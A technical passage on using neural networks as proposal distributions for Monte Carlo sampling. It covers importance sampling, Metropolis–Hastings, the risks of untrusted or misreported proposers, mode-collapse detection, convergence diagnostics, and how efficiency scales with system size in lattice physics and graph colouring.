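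The average weight also estimates the *evidence*, the constant that normalizes prior times likelihood into a posterior, which astronomers use to compare waveform models. Dax and colleagues estimated it with about a tenth of the usual statistical uncertainty. For two events, their estimate was slightly lower than a conventional program's, which could mean that the network had missed part of the posterior. To test this for GW151012, they trained a new proposer on a million samples from the conventional program and weighted its proposals the same way. The logarithm of the evidence was −16,412.89, against −16,412.88 from DINGO. The agreement is reassuring, though the two tests are not fully independent.

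A low effective sample fraction is also a warning. It fell to about 0.001% on a recording with a burst of detector noise and no signal, and to about 0.01% on signals that the researchers had altered to mislead the network. The warning can fail if the network never proposes samples from some part of the posterior, because then no weights reveal the gap.

*Swift sky localization of gravitational waves using deep learning seeded importance sampling* (2021), a forerunner of this approach, corrected a network's rough map of where in the sky a signal came from. Some maps were too crude for the correction to be efficient. Later work on neural estimation in this field includes *BilbyFlow* (2026), a tool intended to be user-friendly.

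### What the corrections guarantee

Rejection sampling and speculative decoding give the strongest guarantee, since every sample they return follows *p* exactly. Plain importance sampling gives an unbiased estimate for any number of draws, though a single estimate can be far off. The self-normalised estimate and the Metropolis–Hastings chain are guaranteed only to converge, so a user who stops early can get a wrong answer even if the algorithm is correct.

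These guarantees hold however good or bad the network is, but they depend on two assumptions that a checker for factors does not need: that the candidates are drawn from the stated *q*, and that *q* gives nonzero probability to everything that *p* does.

All the guarantees also depend on a target distribution that somebody else has specified, and they don't ensure that it is correct. If the chemist's energy formula wrongly implied that the molecule spends 60% of its time in shape A, rejection sampling, importance sampling and the chain would all return 60%. The gravitational-wave event GW200129 may be a real example. Its effective sample fraction was at most 0.4%, and Dax and colleagues suggest that neither of their waveform models may describe it well, because the black holes' orbit was wobbling strongly. If so, more draws would make the samples match the posterior more closely but would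 not correct the unsuitable model behind it.

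## What "valid under any proposal" requires

The theorems behind rejection sampling, importance sampling and Metropolis–Hastings hold for any proposal distribution that meets certain conditions, but not for every adversary. A distribution has fixed probabilities that the trusted procedure can compute, and it yields candidates at random, regardless of what has happened so far in the run. A network that an attacker controls, or that training has shaped in ways nobody understands, may lack both properties. A checker for factors still works with such a network, because multiplying 83 by 97 gives the same product however the two numbers were chosen.

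### When the reported density is wrong

The molecule in the earlier example spends 80% of its time in shape A and 20% in shape B, and the network proposes A 10% of the time and B 90%. Suppose the trusted procedure takes these proposal probabilities from the network's supplier instead of computing them, and the supplier gives them as 50% each. Metropolis–Hastings then calculates the chance of accepting a move from A to B as

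$$\min\left(1,\frac{0.2\times0.5}{0.8\times0.5}\right)=0.25$$

and accepts every move from B to A. A chain in A really moves to B with probability 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225, and a chain in B moves to A with probability 0.1. These flows balance when A's share is

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1+0.225}\approx 0.31.$$

The chain settles at 0.31 instead of 0.8, and running it longer only makes the wrong estimate more precise. Rejection sampling and the self-normalised estimate also converge to 0.31. Speculative decoding would output A 64% of the time.

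Write *q̂* for the reported density. If proposals don't depend on the current state, the chain converges to a distribution proportional to

$$p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{\hat q(x)}.$$

A supplier who can choose *q̂* freely can therefore produce almost any frequencies, as long as the network sometimes proposes each shape. Reporting 97.8% for A and 2.2% for B would bring A's share down to 1%.

The false figures can also make a run look more reliable. The effective sample size is 15.5% of the number of draws with the true densities, but it appears to be 68% when the supplier reports 50% for each shape. A user could catch this supplier by counting the shapes, because ten As in 100 draws would be extremely unlikely if A had a 50% chance each time. But counting doesn't work for a molecule with so many shapes that none turns up twice.

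To fix this, trusted code must compute *q* itself. With a normalizing flow, it can draw the random input, run the network on that input and calculate the stretching factors. The learned parameters remain untrusted, but the software that runs the network becomes part of the trusted base. Proof checking doesn't require this, because Lean's kernel can check a proof produced on any machine.

Rounding can still make the computed density wrong. Nicoli, Anders and colleagues (2023) warn in *Detecting and Mitigating Mode-Collapse for Flow-based Sampling of Lattice Field Theories* that it can be very hard to make a flow reversible to numerical precision. For example, if one layer adds 10¹⁷ and a later one subtracts it, the two cancel in exact arithmetic, so the formula for *q* ignores them. But ordinary 64-bit arithmetic keeps only about 16 digits, so small inputs such as 0.3 are lost in the addition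 and all come out as 0, while the formula still describes a spread of values.

If a network is a black box that outputs only candidates, its user can have a guarantee that accepted answers are correct, but not that they occur with the right frequencies, because the user must trust the supplier's description of the proposal distribution *q*.

Liu and Lee's *Black-box Importance Sampling* (2016) describes a partial way round this for continuous quantities. Their method calculates weights without using any information about how the points were generated. It relies on functions whose average under the target is known to be zero. For the standard bell curve, the average of *f*′(*x*) − *x f*(*x*) is zero for every smooth function *f* that doesn't grow too fast. With *f*(*x*) = *x*, this means that the average of *x*² is 1. The method chooses the weights that bring the weighted averages of a large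 family of such functions as close to zero as possible. The survey *Probabilistic Inference and Learning with Stein's Method* (2026) reports that this has worked well in Bayesian statistics for reducing systematic errors in samples from imperfect chains. But the method can only reweight the points it receives, so if they leave out half of the target, no choice of weights can restore it.

### Random numbers that the proposer can predict

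With the correct densities, Metropolis–Hastings accepts a move from A to B with probability 1/36, or about 0.028. To do this, a program draws a number between 0 and 1 and accepts the move if the number is below 0.028. Suppose the proposer can predict this number and suggests A whenever it is below 0.028. At other times, it suggests B often enough to keep the overall proportions at 10% A and 90% B. A chain that reaches A then never leaves, even though the reported density matches the proportions and the trusted procedure applies its rule correctly.

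Such predictions are possible because most programs use pseudo-random numbers, which a fixed formula generates from a starting value called the seed. Anyone who knows the seed and the formula can calculate the whole sequence. *Unbiased Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Atchadé and Jacob, 2024) lists pseudo-random numbers and limited numerical precision among the possible sources of bias in these chains. In ordinary statistical work, the proposer isn't trying to exploit the generator, so a good generator is enough. Against a capable adversary, the trusted procedure should draw the acceptance number only after the candidate is fixed, and from a source the proposer cannot predict. The sum-check protocol needs the same precaution.

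### Regions that the network almost never proposes

If the network never proposes a particular candidate, no weighting or acceptance rule can produce it. Vaitl, Nicoli and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradients should stay on Path* that estimates then stay biased even with infinitely many samples.

Flows avoid this in theory, because they normally give every outcome some probability, but that may not help much. Suppose the network proposes A once in a billion draws, so that A's importance weight is 800 million. If a user draws a million candidates per run, about 999 runs in 1,000 will contain only Bs, and the plain importance-sampling estimate of A's share will be 0. In the remaining run it will typically be 800. The estimate is useless even though it is unbiased, as the theorem implies, with an average of 0.8 over all runs.

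Nicoli and colleagues therefore define a network's *effective support* as the set of outcomes for which *q*(*x*) exceeds *εp*(*x*), where *ε* is a small threshold. Outcomes outside this set are possible, but a run of realistic length will probably miss them.

The usual way of training these networks encourages such gaps. The network generates candidates, and the training program penalises it by the average of ln(*q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*)) over them. The network that almost always proposes B gets a penalty of only ln(1/0.2), or about 1.6, because the average hardly ever includes an A. Averaging ln(*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)) over the target instead would give a penalty of about 16, but that requires samples from the target, which are usually what the user is trying to get. Nicoli and colleagues show the effect in a physical model whose target has two separate regions of high probability. A flow trained the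 usual way gave biased estimates of the system's free energy.

### A healthy diagnostic with 87% of the target missing

In the gravitational-wave work, Dax and colleagues could tell from a very low effective sample size that something was wrong, but a high one is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. In *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, Xu (2026) built a 16-dimensional target from eight well-separated bell-shaped peaks, and a sampler that reproduced one of them exactly. The sampler missed 87% of the target's probability, but its effective sample size was about 99% of the number of draws.

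For example, if the network for the two-shape molecule always proposes B, every candidate has the same weight, 0.2. Equal weights give the highest possible effective sample size, even though 80% of the target is missing. Effective sample size depends only on how well the network matches the target in the places it visits, so it can detect candidates that are badly spread over those places, but not a network that matches a small part of the target perfectly and misses the rest.

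Networks trained in the usual way can have the same fault. Xu reports flows that covered two of the eight peaks and missed 78–87% of the probability, yet had effective sample sizes of 91–97%.

The average weight contains information that the effective sample size discards. For the network that always proposes B, the average weight is 0.2 instead of 1, and the shortfall of 0.8 is exactly the share of the target that the network misses. Xu proves that this holds in general for regions that the network never visits. Dax and colleagues relied on the same principle when they compared their estimate of the evidence with a conventional program's. But the comparison needs an independent and accurate value for the target's total. Where scientists know the target only up to a constant factor, they must estimate the total another way, which may take a lot of computation or miss the same regions.

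Xu's own check searches the target directly by running an optimiser from many random points to find nearby peaks. It uses each peak's height and curvature to estimate how much probability the peak holds, then compares this with the share of the network's candidates that fall near it. A peak that holds 40% of the target's probability but receives 1% of the candidates adds 39 percentage points to the missing probability.

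On three test targets with known answers, the check used 2.7% of the computation used to train the sampler. Its average error was about 0.02 on one target and 0.001 on the other two. A standard alternative needed 70% to 280% of the training computation and was far less accurate on the hardest target. The check doesn't need *q*, so Xu could also apply it to a sampler whose density nobody can calculate. That sampler had found one of 32 peaks and missed 57% of the probability, and the check's estimate was within 0.003 on average.

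The check takes longer as the number of dimensions grows. At 128 dimensions it took 18.7% of the training time, and Xu expects it to take as long as training at about 700 dimensions. The check also depends on finding the peaks. If a random start has a one-in-1,000 chance of leading to a particular peak, 1,024 starts will all miss it about 36% of the time, however much probability the peak holds. Xu added a test that compares the results of a large and a smaller search. It classed 16 of 60 runs as reliable, and 15 of those were accurate to within 0.01. The test can't detect a peak that both searches miss.

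The method failed on a cluster of 13 atoms, which has about 1,500 stable arrangements. The search found fewer than 450 of them from 6,000 starts. At low temperatures the search was reliable, but one arrangement held nearly all the probability, so a sampler had little else to find. At higher temperatures several arrangements mattered, and the search often missed important ones.

No refinement can remove this weakness entirely. Xu proves that an algorithm that evaluates the target at finitely many points, with finite precision, can never certify that nothing is missing. However many points it evaluates, a new peak holding 99% of the total probability can be added far from all of them. In one dimension, a peak of width 1 at a distance of 13 changes the values at those points by less than 10⁻¹⁶. The algorithm therefore receives the same numbers and gives the same answer for both targets, and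 that answer must be badly wrong for at least one of them.

The proof assumes that the algorithm can only look up the target's values. A mathematician who has the formula can sometimes prove that the target has a single peak, and then the argument no longer applies.

### Proposers that learn during the run

A proposer can also bias a Metropolis–Hastings chain by choosing between proposal distributions according to the chain's state, even if each distribution is valid on its own and accurately reported. Suppose the target gives A a probability of 80%, and the network has one setting that proposes A 80% of the time and another that proposes it 10% of the time. With either setting alone, the chain converges to 80% A.

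With the bad setting, a chain leaves A with probability 0.025 and returns from B with probability 0.1. With the good setting, these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. If the network uses the good setting in A and the bad one in B, the chain leaves A with probability 0.2 and returns with probability 0.1, so it spends a third of its time in A. The opposite choice raises A's share to 97%. An acceptance rule that accounted for the switching could correct for it, but the rule here treats each setting as permanent.

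The same thing can happen by accident. *Coupling and Ergodicity of Adaptive MCMC* (Roberts and Rosenthal, 2005) gives an example with four states in a row, numbered 1 to 4. The chain proposes moves up to a limit of one or two places. A sensible-looking rule sets the limit to two after an accepted move and to one after a rejection. Let the target give state 1 a probability of 1% and state 2 a probability of one in a million, with the rest split equally between states 3 and 4.

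Once the chain is in state 1 with a limit of one place, it can only propose state 2 or a move off the end of the row. It rejects nearly all these proposals, and each rejection keeps the limit at one. On average it stays there for 20,000 steps. It enters this situation far more easily than it leaves, so in the long run it spends about 95% of its time in state 1, which should get 1%. If the limit were fixed at either one or two, the chain would converge to the right frequencies.

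Roberts and Rosenthal prove that an adaptive chain still converges if it meets two conditions. The first, *diminishing adaptation*, is that the changes to the chain's transition probabilities from one step to the next shrink towards zero, though their total over the whole run may be unlimited. The second is that some fixed number of steps brings the chain close to the target from any starting state, with any setting the proposer might use. A weaker condition called containment can replace the second condition. According to *The Containment Condition and AdapFail algorithms* (2013), researchers have verified containment for large classes of adaptive samplers.

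A simpler option is to stop training the network at some point and keep it fixed. Convergence then follows from the ordinary theorem, as long as the fixed chain would converge by itself. Choosing settings without looking at the chain doesn't guarantee convergence. Roberts and Rosenthal describe two valid sets of transition rules that can send a chain back and forth between states 1 and 2 forever if it alternates between them.

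Importance sampling tolerates learning better because each candidate's weight can use the distribution that produced it. The plain estimate therefore stays unbiased even if the network changes after every draw, provided that each version covers the target.

### Deciding when a chain has run long enough

Even with a fixed network and correct densities, a Metropolis–Hastings chain must run for some time before the influence of its starting point fades. Atchadé and Jacob explain that many theorems bound the remaining error, but the bounds usually contain quantities nobody can evaluate. Published runs vary enormously in length. The 1953 paper that introduced the method reports a few dozen passes through the system, while a 2023 study of electoral district maps mentions a run of a trillion steps.

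Users therefore rely on diagnostics. One of the best known, R-hat, runs several chains and compares their averages of some quantity, such as energy. For chains of length *k*,

$$\hat R=\sqrt{\frac{k-1}{k}+\frac{\text{variance between the chains' averages}}{\text{average variance within a chain}}}.$$

If the chains agree, the second fraction is small and R-hat is close to 1, which most users take as a sign of convergence.

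Chains can agree because they have all missed the same shape. Suppose shape B comes in two equally likely versions with different energies, and the network proposes each version half the time and A once in a billion draws. Across four chains of 1,000 steps, the chance that the network ever proposes A is about four in a million. All four chains split their time evenly between the two versions of B, so R-hat is close to 1 and every chain's estimate of A's share is zero.

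*Convergence of Independence Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms in High Dimensions* (Brown, 2026) proves that any diagnostic that depends only on the chains' output can pass an inaccurate run. The proof compares the real target with an easier one that differs only in a region the network rarely proposes. With the same candidates and random numbers, the chains for the two targets are identical until a candidate lands in that region. If none does, a diagnostic that correctly passes the easy run must also pass the inaccurate one. The paper also shows that the probability of a false pass can approach 1 for R-hat.

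Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel (2010), in *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time*, show that diagnosing convergence is hard even when the diagnostic can read the chain's program. The program is short, but the chain it describes may have 2¹⁰⁰ states. The diagnostic also receives a correct upper limit on the time the chain needs. It has to distinguish a chain that is close to its target after *t* steps from one that is still far away after several times as many.

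For a given starting state, the problem is at least as hard as every problem in the class SZK, which researchers believe contains problems that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve. For the worst starting state, it is at least as hard as every problem in coNP. If the diagnostic has no useful limit on the convergence time, the problem is as hard as any in PSPACE. These are worst-case results, so particular chains can be easy to analyse. But unless standard beliefs about these classes are wrong, no efficient diagnostic works for every chain.

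In principle, an untrusted proposer could help here. To test a claim that a chain has not converged after *t* steps, the checker secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to run the chain for *t* steps or much longer, then shows the proposer only the final state. The proposer must guess how long the chain ran. If the two distributions are the same, no proposer can be right more than half the time. If the total variation distance between them is 0.5, the best possible guesser is right 75% of the time, and repeating the test distinguishes this from chance. Bhatnagar and colleagues also give a protocol for proving that a chain is close to its target from a given starting state. An honest proposer might need an impractical amount of computing power for either task.

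### What a finite check can establish

A proof checker doesn't face these difficulties. The theorem that the square of an odd number is odd concerns infinitely many numbers, but its proof covers them all with a general argument, which Lean's kernel checks in a finite number of steps. No later computation can overturn the result if the trusted base is correct. A user who only collects more candidates from a sampler never reaches a final result like this, because the next candidate could come from a region that none of the others revealed.

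Some conditions on samplers can also be proved. In probabilistic programming, a user writes the target as a program that makes random choices, and often writes the proposer the same way. In *Trace types and denotational semantics for sound programmable inference in probabilistic languages* (2020), Lew, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues warn that it is easy to write a sampler that seems to work but gives wrong results. They designed a type system that tracks which random choices a program can make, and proved that every program that passes its checks is sound.

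*Sound Probabilistic Inference via Guide Types* (Wang, Hoffmann and Reps, 2021) extends the idea to programs with branches and recursion. In one example, the target first draws any positive number and, if that number is at least 2, draws another between 0 and 1. A faulty proposer uses only whole numbers for the first draw and skips the second when the first exceeds 10, so it can never produce 2.5 as the first number, or 11 followed by 0.4. The system rejects such a proposer before it runs, usually after a few milliseconds of analysis. The user has to write both the target and the proposer in a restricted language. The check establishes only that the two programs can produce the same outcomes, so it would pass a proposer that suggests one of those outcomes only once in a billion draws.

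A proven upper bound *M* on the importance weights ensures that *q*(*x*) is at least *p*(*x*)/*M* everywhere, so no region that is likely under *p* is almost never proposed. It also shows how many steps are enough to reach a given error. For *M* = 8, the error after *t* steps is at most 0.875^*t*, which falls below 1% after 35 steps. Such a bound is hard to prove for a large network, but a designer can guarantee one by mixing in candidates from a trusted distribution.

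The same knowledge allows *perfect sampling*, which removes the starting error. *A Class Coupler for Perfect Sampling from Continuous Distributions* (2012) describes a version by Corcoran and Tweedie for proposals that don't depend on the current state. It relies on the state with the largest importance weight, which is the hardest to leave and is A in the example. If a chain in A would accept a candidate, a chain in any other state would also accept it with the same random number, so all possible chains merge and the starting state no longer matters. The procedure searches backward from the present for a merger, then follows the merged chain forward to the present, where its state is an exact sample from the target. In the example, a merger has a one-in-eight chance at each step, so the search takes eight steps on average, the same as rejection sampling. The user has to know which state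 has the largest weight, and for some networks no largest weight exists.

*Unbiased couplings* don't need that knowledge. The user runs two chains, *X* and *Y*, with *X* one step ahead, and gives them shared random numbers so that they eventually meet and stay together. The estimate is

$$H=h(X_0)+\sum_{t\ge1}\bigl(h(X_t)-h(Y_{t-1})\bigr),$$

where every term after the meeting is zero. Each term corrects for one step's worth of starting error.

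In the two-shape example, let both chains start in B and let *h* be 1 for A and 0 for B. With probability 0.9, *X* stays in B at its first step, so the chains have already met and *H* is 0. With probability 0.1, *X* moves to A, and the sum then gains 1 at every step until the chains meet, which takes eight steps on average. The expected value of *H* is 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, exactly A's share, although no chain has run long enough to converge.

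Individual estimates are usually 0 and occasionally far above 1, so the user has to average many of them. Atchadé and Jacob acknowledge that the computing time and variance can be prohibitive, but report that improved versions are nearly as efficient as ordinary chains in many settings. *On importance sampling and independent Metropolis-Hastings with an unbounded weight function* (2024) uses a similar coupling to remove the bias of self-normalised importance sampling, but the user cannot fix the running time in advance.

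Couplings don't solve the problem of missing regions either. *Unbiased Markov chain Monte Carlo with couplings* (2017) tests them on a target with two equal humps, at −4 and +4, where the probability of a value above 3 is 0.421. Chains that took small steps and started near 10 usually settled around the hump at +4 and met after nine steps on average, almost always without visiting the other hump. For this probability, 1,000 runs gave a 95% confidence interval of 0.799 to 0.816. The method is still unbiased, because rare runs with extreme values would bring the average down to 0.421, but the 1,000 runs included too few of them.

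## How cost grows as proposals get worse

A sound checker never accepts a bad answer, but it can spend a very long time rejecting them. Suppose the trusted procedure accepts each candidate independently with probability *a*. It then needs 1/*a* candidates on average for each acceptance, so the average cost of an accepted answer is

$$\frac{c_{\text{propose}}+c_{\text{check}}}{a}.$$

If a trusted procedure could produce the answer without the network in time *c*, the network saves time only when *a* is above (*c*_propose + *c*_check)/*c*.

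Ciarella, Trinquier and colleagues (2023), in *Machine-learning-assisted Monte Carlo fails at sampling computationally hard problems*, compared the speed of a conventional Markov chain with that of a neural network on an easy problem before turning to hard ones. The problem was a two-dimensional spin glass, a grid of 100 tiny magnets that each point up or down, where some neighbours tend to point the same way and others opposite ways. The chain, which flips one magnet at a time, took about 0.12 seconds to reach a substantially different arrangement. The network took 0.0003 seconds to propose a whole new arrangement and put it through the Metropolis–Hastings test. It would therefore have matched the chain's speed even if the test had accepted only 0.25% of its proposals. The test accepted nearly all of them, which made the network about a hundred times faster.

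Training adds a fixed amount of computing time, about five minutes at each temperature in this example. The network needed to produce about 2,500 samples at that temperature to make up for it. Abbott, Albergo and colleagues (2022), in *Aspects of scaling and scalability for flow-based sampling of lattice QCD*, write the total computation as the sum of set-up and sampling. For weighted samples, the effective sample fraction replaces *a*.

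The average acceptance rate can badly understate the number of tries needed. Suppose a network solves half of a user's problems with probability 90% per try and the other half with probability 0.1%. Its average acceptance rate is 45%, which suggests about two tries per problem, but the true average is about 500 because each problem in the second half takes about 1,000 tries. The acceptance rate *a* depends on the network, and soundness does not guarantee that it is above zero.

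### How many draws a mismatch requires

For sampling, the cost depends on how far the proposal distribution *q* is from the target *p*. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* is the average logarithm of the importance weight, taken over the target:

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The *Rényi divergence* of order two gives more influence to large weights:

$$D_2(p\,\|\,q)=\ln\sum_x\frac{p(x)^2}{q(x)}.$$

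*D* and *D*₂ are both zero when *q* equals *p*. For the two-shape molecule and the network that proposes shape A 10% of the time, *D* is 1.36 and *D*₂ is 1.86. The effective sample fraction for a long run is exp(−*D*₂), which gives the 15.5% found earlier.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* that about exp(*D*) draws are both necessary and sufficient for importance sampling, where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the target from the proposal distribution. A typical outcome of the target has a weight near exp(*D*), meaning that the network proposes it about exp(*D*) times less often than the target produces it. A much shorter run will probably contain no such outcomes.

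More precisely, let *n* = exp(*D* + *t*) for some *t* ≥ 0. The average error in estimating the mean of *h* is then at most

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_p[h^2]}\left(e^{-t/4}+2\sqrt{P_p\!\left(\ln w> D+t/2\right)}\right).$$

With exp(*D* − *t*) draws, even the average weight, which should be 1, will probably come out too low. Both halves of the theorem are useful only if ln *w* stays close to its average, as it often does in large systems. The theorem gives the exponent, but its constants are too loose to set a practical number of draws. Making the first term 1% requires *t* to be about 18, which multiplies the number of draws by 100 million.

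Suppose the target is a series of 1,000 coin tosses, each with a 60% chance of heads, and the proposer tosses fair coins. Then *D* is 20.1, and exp(*D*) is about 560 million. Choosing the sample size from the variance of the weights would give about 10¹⁷ draws. Rejection sampling would need about 10⁷⁹, because the number of draws depends on the largest weight, which belongs to a run of 1,000 heads. Such a run practically never occurs under either distribution.

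Brown proves a matching result for Metropolis–Hastings chains whose proposals don't depend on the current state. As the system grows, the logarithm of the required number of steps approaches *D*, under similar conditions on the weights. Brown also describes how the error falls around that point. For quantities between −1 and 1, the worst-case average error starts near 2 and approaches

$$2\,(1-\Phi(z)),$$

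where *z* is the number of standard deviations of ln *w* by which the logarithm of the run length exceeds *D*, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the coin example one standard deviation is 6.3. If the limiting formula is accurate there, 560 million steps would leave an error of 1, and reducing it to 0.05 would take about 10¹⁴ steps.

These results concern averages over a run. How fast the chain's current state approaches the target depends on whether the weights have an upper limit, a distinction that *On importance sampling and independent Metropolis-Hastings with an unbounded weight function* credits to Mengersen and Tweedie (1996). If the largest weight is *M*, the earlier bound of (1 − 1/*M*)^*t* applies. If the weights are unbounded, the error cannot keep shrinking by a fixed factor per step, but it still falls at least as fast as *t*^−(*p*−1), up to a constant, when the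 weights have a finite *p*-th moment under the proposal distribution.

For example, the target might be a random waiting time with density *e*^−*x*. A network that proposes times twice as long on average has a largest weight of 2, so the error at least halves with every step. A network that proposes times half as long has no largest weight, because it proposes long waits far too rarely. The *p*-th moment of its weights is then finite only for *p* below 2, and the guaranteed error falls slightly more slowly than 1/*t*. Cutting the error bound tenfold takes three or four more steps with the first network and more than ten times as many steps with the second. It is therefore much safer for proposals to be too spread out than too narrow.

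### What size does to a small error

Suppose a system consists of independent parts, and the network's effective sample fraction for each part is 99%. The fractions multiply, so the fraction for the whole system is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, with 100 parts and 0.004% with 1,000 parts. With 10,000 parts, the fraction is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. It falls even though the network is equally accurate on each part, because a weight for the whole system combines the errors in all the parts.

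Real systems rarely split into independent parts, but distant regions of a large one can be nearly independent. Abbott and colleagues derive the corresponding rule for a fixed network that works locally, when someone trains it on one volume and then uses it on a larger one:

$$\text{ESS}(V)=\text{ESS}(V_0)^{V/V_0},$$

where ESS is the effective sample fraction. Keeping 37% with 10,000 parts requires 99.99% for each part.

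The loss depends on the square of the error, so this requirement is less demanding than it sounds. *Evaluating generative samplers for lattice field theory by scale* (Iso and Wang, 2026) finds that, in an exactly solvable model, a relative error of *ε* in the spread of one component adds about *ε*²/2 to *D*₂. An effective fraction of 99% corresponds to an error of about 14%, and 99.99% to about 1.4%. A hundred times as many parts therefore require ten times the accuracy.

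### Measurements from lattice physics

Physicists have tested these predictions most thoroughly in lattice field theory. They replace space, or space and time, with a grid and give a field a value at each point. A formula called the action determines the relative probability of each configuration of values. Conventional chains slow down badly near a phase transition, where distant parts of the grid fluctuate together, so a network that proposes whole configurations could save a lot of time.

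In their solvable model, Iso and Wang calculated the acceptance rate for a proposer with a fixed error. It was 74% on a 16 × 16 grid, 55% on 32 × 32, 23% on 64 × 64 and 1.6% on 128 × 128. They then trained networks for a model with interactions, close to its phase transition. Acceptance fell from 43% on the 16 × 16 grid to 0.5% on 64 × 64. The effective sample fraction fell from 30% to about 0.06%, so 10,240 configurations were equivalent to about six independent ones.

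The figures for the trained networks may make them look worse than they are. These networks build each configuration in 250 small random steps, and the weight covers the whole path, so it can vary even when the final configurations are accurate. But a finite run can also miss rare, very large weights, which makes its estimates too favourable. In one solvable case, the true effective fraction was 0.0017%, but runs of 300,000 draws typically gave a figure nearly 60 times higher.

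*Stochastic Path Sampler For Lattice Field Theory* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar decline on narrow grids, from 16 × 8 to 64 × 8. The effective fraction fits 0.98 × exp(−0.0011*n*), where *n* is the number of grid points. This gives 85% on the smallest grid and 56% on the largest, and would give about 1% on a 64 × 64 grid if the formula still held. The acceptance rate eventually falls exponentially too, but its exponent is only a quarter as large, so a sampler judged by acceptance rate can still seem efficient on larger grids. On the 64 × 8 grid near the transition, the test still accepted 58% of proposals.

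More training can counteract the decline, but the amount needed grows with the size of the system. Chen and colleagues needed more training iterations on larger grids to reach the same effective fraction. Kreit, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Scalable Normalizing Flows for the Hubbard Model*, measured this growth for a standard model of interacting electrons in a crystal. They trained each network until the accept–reject step accepted 20% of its proposals. With a fixed network design, the training time grew exponentially with the number of sites in the crystal.

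Abbott and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on such trends. In one test, increasing the number of samples per training step over time, instead of reducing the size of the adjustments, cut the computation needed to reach an effective fraction of 20% by a factor of about 110, but only by a factor of about 12 for 60%. They also recall the "Berlin wall" of around 2001, when measured trends implied that conventional simulations with realistic particle masses would be practically impossible, but new algorithms soon made them possible.

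They also argue that useful calculations are still possible under the exponential rule, because physicists don't need unlimited volumes. State-of-the-art simulations of the strong nuclear force use boxes about 4 to 10 correlation lengths wide, where a correlation length is roughly the distance over which the field's values stay related. In four dimensions, though, such a box contains 256 to 10,000 nearly independent regions. At the upper end, an effective fraction of 99% per region would be far too low, so the argument depends on networks becoming much more accurate.

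### Colouring problems that defeat the network

Ciarella and colleagues chose a harder test, using ten colours to colour random graphs with 250 points and an average of 40 edges per point. The target distribution gives higher probability to colourings in which fewer edges join points of the same colour, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly it does so. Below a temperature of about 0.18, the number of steps needed by a chain that recolours one point at a time grows exponentially with the size of the graph, because the good colourings form a huge number of separate clusters.

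The networks failed well above that temperature, in two ways. Some were trained on correct samples, which a user with a hard problem wouldn't have. They did well at a temperature of 1, but their acceptance rate fell exponentially as the temperature dropped, sometimes until no proposal passed even in the longest run. These networks were already failing at 0.5, where the ordinary chain still worked.

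Other networks learned by generating colourings and scoring them against the target. The test accepted their proposals often enough, but the chain never left a small region. The samplers that looked efficient while missing most of their target had the same fault.

Larger networks didn't help, because they mainly memorised their training examples. Results were similar with fewer colours and edges. These results cover only the networks that Ciarella and colleagues tried in 2023, and a different design might do better. But they show that a network can be a hundred times faster than a conventional chain on one problem and useless on another of similar size.

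Finding a single good colouring is easier than sampling all of them in the right proportions, because a network that produces colourings from only one cluster can still find one, while a sampler has to cover every cluster. Ciarella and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network built to find a single colouring did about as well as the best local search methods, but no better.

### Correcting only what matters

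Leaving harmless errors uncorrected can avoid the exponential loss. Iso and Wang compared two proposers on a 128 × 128 grid, both with an effective sample fraction of about 0.004%. One underestimated the susceptibility, which measures how much the field's overall average fluctuates, by 32%. The other gave exactly the right value because its errors affected only fine detail.

Correcting a proposer's errors can make an estimate worse when those errors don't affect the quantity being estimated. Iso and Wang estimated the susceptibility using two proposers with such errors. Statistical errors were about 3 and 12 times larger with weights for the whole configuration than with weights for the relevant component alone, because the other factors in the weight added noise without correcting anything that affected the susceptibility.

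They therefore applied the Metropolis–Hastings test to a single number, the magnetization (the field's average over the grid). In the usual acceptance rule, *p* and *q* then describe only how often each magnetization occurs. With the trained networks, this test accepted 92% of proposals on the 16 × 16 grid and 78% on 64 × 64, where the test on whole configurations accepted 0.5%. It also works with networks for which the probability of a whole configuration can't be calculated, because it doesn't use that probability.

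The guarantee is correspondingly narrower. Each magnetization occurs with the right frequency, but the rest of the configuration still follows the network's distribution. The user also has to know what those frequencies should be, which may take a separate calculation. Iso and Wang calculated them on the two larger grids by measuring how strongly the action pushes the magnetization up or down at each value.

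A conventional chain then ran after each test to repair the remaining detail. In the solvable model, about 42 updates brought the remaining errors below 1% on a grid of any size, provided the correlation length stayed the same. In the model with interactions, the repairs disturbed the magnetization. For an untrained proposer with poor fine detail, the susceptibility on the 64 × 64 grid fell by about a fifth and was still 7.5% too low after 80 updates. Running ten of the updates before the test removed the visible error. The combined method generally keeps some bias after any finite number of updates, so it loses the exact guarantee but keeps the amount of computation manageable.

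Another approach is to have the network make only a small change. In *Variance reduction in lattice QCD observables via normalizing flows*, Abbott, Boyda and colleagues (2026) estimated how certain quantities respond to a slight change in a parameter of the action. They used a network to turn configurations from a conventional sampler into configurations for the changed action. The two distributions are so similar that the weights stay close to 1. The method reduced the variance of the estimates by a factor of 10 to 60, so the same precision needed far fewer configurations. The improvement was about the same on larger grids, because the noise grows with volume at the same rate with and without the network.

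### Moving in smaller steps

The trusted procedure can judge changes to one part at a time instead of judging a whole proposal at once. If the test accepts each change with probability 99%, making one change in each of 10,000 parts takes about 10,100 tries. But successive states are similar, so the chain may take many passes to reach a very different one. The conventional chain for the spin glass took about 12,000 passes, which is why whole-system proposals were so much faster there.

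A related method gradually changes an easy distribution into the target, making small moves along the way. Kreit and colleagues found that the number of steps needed for a given effective sample fraction grew only in proportion to the number of sites. They concluded that this method scaled best for the Hubbard model, ahead of the networks. They expect that networks combined with such moves could scale equally well if the number of moves also grew with the system, but they had not yet tested this.

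*Sequential Monte Carlo*, also known as particle filtering, builds many candidates in parallel. Its main idea, as Chatterjee and Diaconis describe it, is to copy candidates with large weights and drop those with small ones after some of the steps. The copies start again with equal weights, so errors don't keep multiplying within each candidate.

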